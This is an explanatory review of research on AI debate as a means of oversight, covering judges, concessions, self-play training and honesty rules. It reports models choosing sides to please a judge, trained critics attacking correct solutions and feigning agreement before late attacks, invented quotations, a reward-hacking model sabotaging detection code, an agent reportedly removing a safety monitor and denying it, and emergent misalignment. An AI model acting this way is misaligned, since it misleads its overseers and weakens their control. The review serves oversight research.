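The setup lacked a judge and an instruction to win, two important features of debate-based oversight. The models' task was to contribute thoughtful opinions to an online forum, where moving toward the middle can be reasonable. The questionnaire also recorded the models' reported stances, and a debater could report a moderate view while still arguing strongly for its side. The results are best read as a warning about prompts that only tell a model what it believes. They also give developers a reason to keep debates short, which should sacrifice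 little if, as Elasky and colleagues found, the opening speeches provide most of the benefit.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues described a judge to models and let them choose a side on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. One question was whether a teacher should ignore a student's cheating, knowing that the student has had a hard time and must pass the exam. Another was whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

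The researchers first put 300 questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked each question five times, and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. To keep only stable views, they then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

Next, the researchers told a model that its goal was to persuade a judge, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description to conflict with the model's prior view. When one model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. They also asked the models to choose a side without describing the judge.

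With no description, the models rarely departed from their prior views. With a description, all four departed from them much more often, both in debate and in consultancy (*p* < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

No one had argued yet, so the models can't have been responding to reasons. Researchers could test whether they were pleasing the judge or just trying to win by keeping the description and changing the goal, for example by asking the model to choose the side that would most help the judge reach a sound decision. A model that was only trying to win should then return to its own view. Researchers could also ask for the model's opinion again after the debate to check whether the switch extended beyond the debate.

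The experiment can't show whether models would have kept their chosen side under pressure, because the prompts forbade them to abandon it.

### Why did models win more with their own views?

Carro and colleagues then had every pair of models debate all 145 questions, with each model arguing both sides. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

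1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. They then treated each model as two players, one arguing for its prior view and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own views.

Some models were much better than others at arguing against their own views. When the debaters spoke in turn, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly equal ratings for defending their own views, but Sonnet ranked well below o3 overall because its performance dropped further when it argued the other side.

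The paper interprets these wins as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On factual questions, this would favor the correct answer when the model's belief is correct, but when the belief is wrong, the correct answer would get the weaker advocate, as it does with self-defeating arguments.

But they may have won these debates because of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tended to favor the same side of a question no matter who argued it.

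| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the judge's more frequent choice | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking simultaneously | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's beliefs probably played a substantial role. They didn't measure those beliefs, but most language models would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. So a debater defending its own view would usually be defending the judge's view too.

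The judge's existing preference could fully explain why debaters win more often when they argue for their own views. Suppose the judge picks the side it already favors 85% of the time, regardless of the arguments, and the model's view matches the judge's on 90% of questions. Debaters arguing for their own views would then win 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the time, even if they argued no better than their opponents. Some answers may also be easier for any model to defend. Having each model argue both sides controls for differences in skill between models, but not for an advantage that one answer has regardless of who defends it.

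Another problem is that the debate prompts told both sides to persuade an invented character, such as a vindictive judge, while the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and wasn't playing that character. A model arguing against its prior view was often writing for an imaginary judge who already agreed with the position it was defending. Arguments that would please a supporter of vigilante justice may have hurt its case with the actual judge.

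Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that the same model had made for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also contained somewhat more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that lying takes more effort, at least for people, and leads to more elaborate stories.

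A simpler explanation is that unpopular positions need more support. A debater can defend honesty about one's certifications in a sentence, but defending exaggeration takes reasons and examples. The better-supported argument can still lose if the judge already favors honesty. There may also be no paradox, because the two results came from different AI models doing different tasks. One model chose a side, and the other rated qualities such as clarity.

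The most useful check would be to ask the judge for its answer before each debate, then look at the questions where that answer differs from the debater's prior view. If debaters still do better when arguing for their own views on those questions, the judge's opinion can't be the reason. The group's 2026 study (Carro and colleagues) recorded judges' prior beliefs, but it assigned sides by which claim was true and did not compare those sides with the debaters' own beliefs. Combining the two designs would largely settle whether the judge's opinion explains the difference.

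### Giving in to reasons or to pressure

More recent models also shift toward the views of the people they talk to. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 conversations between 13 models and users who argued for or against a claim. The share of replies that matched the user's view rose from 22% at the start to 71% by the last turn in the direct-question part of the test, and from 41% to 78% in the indirect part.

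These large changes may not all be sycophancy. The measure counts any match with the user's view, so a model that starts out neutral and becomes more willing to take sides will match more often. Users may also have given good reasons for their views. And the models were talking with users they normally try to help, not defending a side before a judge.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests how models could sway each other without good reasons when they discuss how to grade a text. A model with a more confident tone or a better-organized argument may win over one whose assessment is more accurate. An argument made early and repeated can also frame the discussion for the other models. The paper offers these as possible explanations, supported by selected cases.

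Most of the studies above can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure, because their models saw an answer and the reasoning for it together. Hao and colleagues' consensus study can go further, because it also showed models the others' answers without the reasoning. But even an answer alone is some evidence. If nine people independently solved a problem and disagree with you, it is sensible to check your work. Nine copies of one model are weaker evidence, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

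Another approach is to apply the same social pressure to right and wrong answers. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had groups of judges discuss a debate before deciding. When the judges in a group were similar, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even though those who were right had reported more confidence. If good reasons had driven the changes, the wrong minority should have moved more. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed. The study tested judges, but the same comparison would work for debaters.

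In the code example, a researcher could assign "no bug" to a model, tell it to win, and vary only the opponent's reply. The opponent could show that the function returns 0 for −5 and −2, offer a plausible but mistaken objection, just insist that the function is broken, or say nothing before the model's next turn. If the model concedes mostly after seeing the test result, it is responding to evidence. If it concedes about as often when the opponent just insists, the judge can learn very little from its concessions. Repeating the test with a correct function, where the opponent has no failing input to show, would show how often the model gives up a true answer.

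The same method works for pressure from the judge. The researcher could keep the exchange the same and tell the debater that the judge gives its side either a 20% or an 80% chance of being right. That number contains no new evidence about the function, so if the debater's claims about the code change with it, the debater is responding to the judge. The debater could still reasonably change which arguments it emphasizes.

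## What does training to win do to a debater's arguments and honesty?

Most of the debaters described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Irving and colleagues proposed training models on the verdicts of their own debates. In the experiments that have tried this, debaters learned to quote more evidence, but critics also learned to attack correct solutions.

### How self-play training works

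In self-play training, one model argues both sides of a question and is trained on the judge's verdict. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), two copies of Claude 2 were given a passage hidden from the judge. Each copy wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's.

The essential part of each copy's reward was the logarithm of the judge's odds on its answer. If the judge gave answer A an 80% chance, the odds were four to one, so the copy defending A earned about 1.39 and the copy defending B lost the same amount. If a better argument for B had left the judge only 60% sure of A, the copy defending B would have lost only about 0.41.

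On every question, the model practices defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once. The truth affects the reward only if the right answer is easier to defend convincingly.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge apparently became better at reading debates.

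That result is better evidence for training judges than for training debaters. Each accuracy figure covers debaters of many strengths, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The judge did make more mistakes when one debater was much stronger than the other, though training reduced this problem.

### Learning to quote but not to rebut

Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find a link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used the same kind of hidden-story questions but kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

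The debater was a small Llama model that first learned to imitate debates by people and GPT-4. In the self-play stage, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side at each of its two turns. The debate continued from both, and each speech's reward, *r*, was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Training then pushed the model toward the better speech, with a strength that depended on the gap between the rewards:

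target preference for the first speech = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If the first speech led to an average confidence of 65% and the second to 45%, the target is about 80%. If the second led to 63%, the target is only about 53%, so the model learns little from the comparison.

After training, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated others. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate when judging debates between two copies of the trained debater than between two copies of the earlier version. The debater's reward never depended on which answer was right, so it learned to argue in ways that helped the judge just by trying to win.

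The debater learned, in part, to use more evidence. The fully trained version quoted 96% more words from the story than the earlier version. Consultants that trained on the same judge without an opponent came to quote 70% less, although that trend was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech was repeated from its first.

The debaters' skills also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained on. Their win rates with the training judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had probably learned what persuaded one particular judge.

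The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed very little. The following results compare debate with three kinds of consultancy.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge did almost as well with the consultants in the third row, who never saw each other's speeches, as with a debate. The two-point difference may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had also trained against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts.

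A transcript that Arnesen and colleagues published suggests one reason. The question was whether a family in a story was traveling as missionaries or to make money. Both fully trained debaters opened their second speeches by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, and each claimed that the story never mentions the motive the other was arguing for. A judge who sees only quotations can't check whether something is missing from the story. An objection that either debater can make, whatever the text contains, also gives the judge no reason to prefer one side.

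### Critics that attack correct solutions

Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had equal roles, spoke simultaneously and could quote a real text. In 2026, researchers posted an update on an experiment with none of these features. They used reinforcement learning to train models in a proposer-critic debate about mathematics, using the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed fixed during training. In the short version of the debate, the proposer presented a solution, the critic assessed it and the judge decided. In the long version, the proposer could reply to the critic, who then spoke last.

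The team compared both versions with two kinds of training that had no critic. In consultancy, the proposer tried to persuade the judge, and the team expected this to work worst. The other kind rewarded the proposer for correct answers, and the team expected it to work best.

Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate ended up between consultancy and training on correct answers, as the team had predicted. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, all four methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already identify almost every wrong solution when training began.

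These comparisons are only suggestive. The team plotted a single random seed and had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. It also didn't run a version with an untrained critic, so the experiment can't show that training the critic helped. A fixed critic may do better than a trained one, according to unpublished work mentioned in the update.

The solutions improved, but after the first 50 steps of the long debate, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by calling it incomplete or not good enough to count as a proof. In the long debate, it also learned to begin by saying that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the final speech. The Qwen judge also began rejecting more correct solutions,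 but more gradually.

The team attributes this mainly to two of its own rules. The critic's reward depended on getting the solution rejected, so when the solution was correct, the critic couldn't win honestly. The critic also spoke last. It agreed at first, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, then attacked when the proposer had no turn left.

The first problem gets worse as training improves the proposer. If 60% of solutions are correct at the start, the critic has a real error to point out in 40% of debates. If training raises the proposer's accuracy to 90%, that share falls to 10%, and the critic mostly practices attacking correct solutions. The team had let the proposer choose its own solution partly to follow the 2018 proposal's principle that the game shouldn't force anyone to lie. But giving the critic a fixed opposing role brought back much of the pressure to lie.

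This critic was about as firm as a debater can be. It pushed for rejection every time and agreed only to set up later attacks. Because it did this whether or not the solution was right, its firmness was useless to the judge. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, but this didn't keep the critic honest. The team hasn't tested training without the note.

Solutions could keep improving despite the bad verdicts because training compared each attempt's reward with the average for the proposer's eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge will reject most correct attempts, but a correct attempt still earns more on average than a wrong one. The proposer stops learning to be right only if the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

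The team suggests that a dishonest critic might be acceptable to a developer who cares only about the solutions. This seems too relaxed, because in self-play the same model writes the solutions and critiques them, so the model that later answers people's questions has also practiced arguing that correct solutions are wrong.

The team proposes penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. The team doesn't know whether these changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to subtler tricks. Elasky and colleagues' rule that a critic must keep its initial stance would at least have prevented the late reversals.

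### Is arguing an assigned answer lying?

The critic that called a correct solution incorrect made a false statement. Whether it lied depends on what it believed, which the team didn't measure, and on what kind of statement the judge took the claim to be.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. Sincere assertions are first-person claims that something is true, while performative assertions are ones that both speakers know aren't a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so a model isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay or says something false at a user's request.

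This fits assigned-position debate well. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz also treats playing devil's advocate as performative. If the judge in the code example knows the protocol assigned "no bug" to one debater, that debater can argue the function is correct without claiming to believe it.

The judge has to know that the debater is arguing an assigned position. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. If a developer shows a human rater one debater's speech and presents it as a model's honest assessment, that deceives the rater, even if the same speech wouldn't be deceptive in a properly explained debate. Anthropic also forbids businesses that build products on Claude from instructing it to give users false information that could deceive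 them.

Even a fully informed judge may have agreed only to one-sided argument, not to invented evidence. If the "no bug" debater reports that the function returned −2 for −5 and −2, the claim persuades the judge only because it sounds like a real test result. If a developer announced that debaters may invent results, a false report would be part of the performance, but the judge would have to ignore honest reports too, since they look the same. It makes more sense to tell everyone that the arguments are performative and the reports of evidence are not.

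Whether selective emphasis is dishonest also depends on the setting. In sincere conversation, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. An advocate's speech is selective almost by definition, so Claude would break this rule by presenting one as a balanced assessment.

Protocols are harder to classify when the second model, the critic, may agree or object. The judge will naturally take the critic's choice as its real opinion, so an unfounded objection is deceptive. A critic that must always object is performing rather than deceiving, provided the judge knows the rule. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, an unfounded objection is therefore a clearer breach of honesty when the critic is prompted to confirm correct solutions than when it is prompted to give the strongest evidence against a solution.

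A model that doesn't want to defend its assigned answer could also be dishonest by arguing badly on purpose. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining all or part of a task instead of deliberately doing worse while implying that it is doing its best. A Claude debater that objects to its assignment should therefore say so. This also helps the judge, who might otherwise take a deliberately weak case as evidence that the position is weak.

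### What OpenAI asks of its models

In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organized the new version around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

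Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the Spec, a model can also take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Together, these provisions seem to let a debater argue for "no bug" but not lie about a test it has run.

How much a debater may leave out is less clear. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the Spec, which told models not to lie "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context." Applied strictly to a debate, that rule would require the "no bug" debater to mention the failing test even if nobody asked. This is close to the duty Marvin Frankel wanted to impose on trial lawyers, and it goes well beyond what Anthropic expects of a performative speech.

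The Spec also affects whom a debater should obey. The 2025 version ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and gives commands inside quoted text no authority by default (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the ranking is fundamentally unchanged in the new version. So an opponent's demand to concede is just part of the argument if the speech reaches the debater as quoted text, but the model may treat it as a request it should honor if the protocol delivers the speech as a user's message. Researchers who measure how easily debaters give in should therefore report how the protocol delivers each speech.

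A debater that gives up because it privately thinks its side is wrong defeats the purpose of the debate, which is to check that private opinion. The debater might conclude that it should give up because OpenAI wants its models to grasp what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word, and a developer who tells a debater to win presumably wants a correct verdict. But in a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants."

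Mowshowitz also describes a new section that asks models to flag evidence of compromised oversight and any disagreement with people's decisions. This suggests a better option for the debater, which is to keep arguing within the rules and report the problem to the developer separately. If a critic discovers that the judge will believe any strongly worded objection, it has found a serious flaw in the oversight that the developer needs to know about. But a critic trained only on verdicts gets more reward for exploiting the flaw than for reporting it.

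Neither company's document shows how its models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Does the habit spread beyond the debate?

Even if a debater's speeches don't count as lies, practicing them could change how the model behaves elsewhere. This matters under the 2018 proposal because the trained model is supposed to answer questions afterward without a debate. Some research suggests that language models may not drop a role as easily as Samuel Johnson thought lawyers do.

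Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The training data contained nothing about ethics or AI's role in society. Afterward, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and sometimes said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the same questions.

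The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code stayed the same, but the broader misbehavior didn't appear. So the effect depended on what the training examples implied about the assistant, and not just on its code. The assistant was secretly harming a trusting user in the original examples, but doing what the user wanted in the modified ones.

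Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

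A possible remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the user has requested the unwanted behavior, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. Training should change the model's general character less if the prompt already explains the behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals but mostly answered in English.

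MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method also worked when a model learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, misbehavior on their other tests fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated on the programming tasks more than 99% of the time.

None of these experiments involved debate, and the effects of debate training could be weaker or stronger than they suggest. Arguing a side that the judge knows is assigned seems much more innocent than secretly giving a user unsafe code. On the other hand, a debater may train on far more examples, and it is directly rewarded for whatever persuades the judge.

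If the results carry over, the wording of a debater's prompt matters even when it doesn't change what the debater says. An assigned-position prompt already partly resembles inoculation, because it tells the model to argue for an answer whether or not it agrees. The setup in the Qwen experiment was riskier, because the critics' prompts included a note about seeking the truth while the reward favored harsh objections to correct solutions. A model trained this way might learn that a request for the truth is compatible with making up an objection. An instruction to make the strongest possible case against every solution would describe the rewarded behavior more accurately, though it would give the critic less reason to admit that a solution is right.

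An ordinary debate prompt might not inoculate against everything a debater learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the same method and found that it worked better with prompts that more strongly elicited the unwanted behavior before training. An instruction to defend "no bug" will reliably produce one-sided arguments, but it may rarely produce invented test results. If the debater discovers that inventing results wins debates, the instruction may do little to keep that habit from spreading. Asking for invented results might prevent this, but it would fill the debates with false evidence.

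Researchers could test whether the critic's habit spreads beyond debate by asking the trained model for an ordinary code review. They could give it a corrected version of the function, which starts from the first number in the list instead of 0, and specify that the list is never empty. If the model claims to find a bug, the habit may have spread. Giving the same task to the untrained model and to one trained only on correct answers would show whether the debate training was responsible.

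## How can a debate protocol reward holding a position only when it should be held?

A debater trained on verdicts will learn to concede if conceding earns more reward than continuing to argue. Developers can therefore make debaters more or less firm by changing how much reward each option earns, but the simplest way of doing this rewards debaters for predicting the judge's verdict rather than for being right.

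### The price of a concession

Suppose that winning pays 1, losing pays −1 and conceding the whole question pays *c*. A debater with probability *p* of winning can expect *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, from arguing to the end. Conceding is worth more when

*p* < (1 + *c*)/2.

If conceding scores the same as losing (*c* = −1), the threshold is zero and a debater never gains by conceding. If *c* = 0, it concedes whenever it expects to lose. If *c* = −0.4, the threshold is 0.3. In the code example, the "no bug" debater might give itself a 5% chance of winning after the judge has seen the function return 0 for −5 and −2. Its expected score from continuing to argue is then −0.9, so it does better to concede and take −0.4.

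Now suppose the judge can't run the function and has trouble following the other debater's explanation of why negative numbers break it. That debater is right but estimates its chance of winning at only 0.25. Its expected score from arguing on is −0.5, so it concedes too, while its opponent keeps defending a false answer. Changing *c* doesn't solve this, because truthful and untruthful debaters with the same chance of winning face the same choice. The problem is worst with weak judges, whom debate is supposed to help.

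Debaters may also misjudge their chances. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy questions and privately bet on their own chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average bet rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, and in 62% of debates both sides finished at 75% or higher. Debaters this confident would rarely concede for −0.4.

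Raising *c* to compensate for overconfidence would make accurate debaters concede too often. A debater that has a 30% chance of winning but believes it has a 60% chance won't concede unless *c* is above 0.2, and at that level an accurate debater would concede some debates it was more likely than not to win. These models only placed bets and never learned from the results, so training on real verdicts might correct their overconfidence.

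### Checking a sample of concessions

A better payoff would depend on whether the abandoned position was false. Developers can't establish that for every question, but they could pick some conceded debates at random and investigate them thoroughly. Suppose they check a fraction *s* of concessions, pay a bonus of *b* if the abandoned position was false and charge a penalty of *b* if it was true. For a debater that gives its own side a probability *q* of being right, conceding is now worth

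*c* + *sb*(1 − 2*q*).

With *c* still at −0.4, checks on one concession in ten and *b* = 4, the results are:

| Debater's confidence that its side is right (*q*) | Value of conceding | Concedes if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 | 46% |
| 50% | −0.40 | 30% |
| 90% | −0.72 | 14% |

A debater that is 90% sure its position is right will now keep arguing when it has a 25% chance of winning, while one that is 90% sure its position is wrong will concede with the same chance.

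The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some reason to think that a model could learn from such checks. They trained a critic on mathematics problems. It learned to assess solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct assessments, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the true verdict. Rewarding accurate concessions directly may therefore work better than relying on the judge to reward them. But this critic's reward used the true answer to every problem, and a debater whose bonus depends on a one-in-ten check would get a much noisier signal.

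The selection has to be random so that debaters can't predict which questions developers will check, just as Alice can't predict which subclaim Bob will pick in the protocol by Li and colleagues. If developers check only the questions that are easy to settle, debaters may learn to concede honestly only on those.

### Does telling the truth pay better?

A protocol can produce accurate verdicts without rewarding truthfulness. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a protocol in which a model picks an answer and the judge simply believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so this judge would be very accurate, but the model would get the same reward for lying.

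Their benchmark measures the incentive instead, by having a model argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that. Then

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

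If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Zero means that lying pays as well as telling the truth.

In a small experiment with 100 problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of this score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.24 and consultancy about 0.3. For simultaneous debate, 1.4 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% when judging alone, a modest gain. The judge scored 1.23 when it read a single argument without questioning its author, so conversation seems to have given the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. All these scores depend on the assumption that a model told to argue for a wrong answer behaves like one that chose to deceive.

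We can apply the idea to concessions by comparing the debaters' whole payoffs. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the truthful debater has a 90% chance of winning each of 80, but only a 25% chance on each of the other 20, where the opponent has a misleading argument. Both debaters know which answer is right, and if one concedes, the other gets the full reward for winning.

| Rule | Right answer wins | Truthful debater's average | Untruthful debater's average | Difference |
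|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concessions | 77% | 0.54 | −0.54 | 1.08 |
| Concessions pay −0.4 | 80% | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.84 |
| The same, with the bonus and penalty above | 85% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The same, with the penalty only | 85% | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.92 |

Concessions make the verdicts more accurate here but reduce the advantage of telling the truth, because a debater caught defending a false answer can limit its loss by conceding. A bonus for conceding reduces that advantage further. This may not matter much if the protocol assigns the sides, since the debater didn't choose the false answer. But if the model picks its own answer, that advantage is its incentive to pick the true one, so developers should penalize it for abandoning true answers but not give it a bonus for withdrawing false ones.

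### Other rules and their costs

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The critic may agree | Critics have to attack correct work | Critics may approve wrong work |
| Debaters may concede single points | The judge can't find the real disagreement | Conceding the wrong point can lose the debate |
| The judge may leave a question undecided | The judge has to guess | A losing debater gains by causing confusion |
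| Both sides write their final statements at once | One side gets the last word | Nobody can answer a false claim in a final statement |
| Critics pay for unfounded objections | Critics bluff and quibble | Critics may not mention real flaws that are hard to prove |
| Debaters don't see the judge's views | Debaters tell the judge what the judge wants to hear | Debaters can't address the judge's actual misunderstanding |
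| Debaters must disclose adverse evidence | Debaters hide what they find | Debaters have a reason not to look |

Letting the critic agree does little if the reward still favors disagreement. The critic that Kenton and colleagues told to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved just like the critic told to attack, and both learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The solver trained with these critics still reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. An unyielding critic can therefore improve training, at least when its influence over the judge is limited. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room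 to explain subtle errors.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic win alongside the proposer, which removes the penalty for honest agreement. But if developers trained both models this way, the two might learn to agree on everything. Checking a sample of the critic's approvals would discourage that.

The best-developed rules for partial concessions come from 2019 research at OpenAI, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. People debated physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Each debater made a short argument and objected to parts of the other's. Debaters could then cede an objection, which made it part of their own argument, or challenge it. The next round was about one of the challenged objections, and whoever won that round won the debate. Debaters therefore had good reason to challenge an objection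 only if they were willing to stake the debate on it. If a debater ceded every objection, the judge assumed that each would probably have held up.

A debater can also seem to hold its position while changing what the position means, as dishonest debaters did in these debates by exploiting vague wording. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit them. This is easy to arrange with AI models but hard to imitate with people.

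An undecided verdict needs a carefully chosen score. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a debater with a 25% chance of winning gains half a point on average by confusing the judge into a draw. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried allowing draws and did no better than with no critic, though they give few details. It may help to allow undecided verdicts on individual points. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes an adjudicator that rules on each challenge and rebuttal separately and can call any of them unresolved. A judge could then leave one point open and still decide the question on the others.

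The case for simultaneous final statements rests partly on 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of six model pairings when debaters spoke in turn. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and turn-based debate on their own measure, but a second-speaker advantage could cancel out in that measure if truthful and untruthful debaters go second equally often. Debaters cannot answer each other's final statements when these are simultaneous, but banning new evidence from them would reduce the harm.

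Penalties for unfounded objections work only if someone can recognize that an objection is unfounded. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, critics invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts. Software can detect invented quotations without the judge, so developers can penalize them heavily and leave debatable objections to the debaters.

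Critics also need a chance to discard bad objections before speaking. The research group Arcadia Alignment saved money by running critics without private reasoning. These critics often raised and retracted several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped trusting them.

Leaving the judge's views out of the prompt hides them only from debaters that aren't trained on that judge's verdicts. Otherwise, debaters can learn what the judge likes from the rewards. Developers could make this harder by using several different judges.

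### Testing firmness and choice together

Researchers could separate the effect of choosing a side from the effect of being free to concede by running four versions of a debate with the same questions, models and judges.

| | Firm | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned** | Fixed sides, no concessions | Fixed sides, concessions allowed |
| **Chosen** | One debater picks its answer, no concessions | One debater picks its answer, concessions allowed |

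The firm debaters would get the no-concession rule from the 2025 prompts by Carro and colleagues. The yielding debaters could concede a point, or the whole question, once they had no good-faith argument left. All four groups would get the same rule against misreporting evidence, to keep the effects of firmness separate from those of dishonesty.

Researchers should use the judge's accuracy as the main outcome and report it separately for questions the model answers correctly on its own and questions it answers incorrectly. They should also measure how often debaters abandon true and false answers, how often debaters misreport evidence, how well the judge's confidence matches its accuracy, and how much more reward a truthful debater receives than an untruthful one.

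Such an experiment needs about 1,050 independent verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 76% to 81% at the usual significance level. If the model's own answer is wrong on 16% of questions, only about 170 of each group's verdicts would concern those questions, so researchers should add more hard questions.

Training could also undo whatever the prompts achieve, as it did with the critics in the study by Kenton and colleagues, so a later version should vary the payoffs too. Arcadia Alignment can preview the effects of training without doing it. It samples many versions of each speech and works out what would happen if each side used the versions that get it the best results from the judge. This cost about $500 a question for debates with a critique and a rebuttal, which is affordable for a few dozen questions but not for a thousand.

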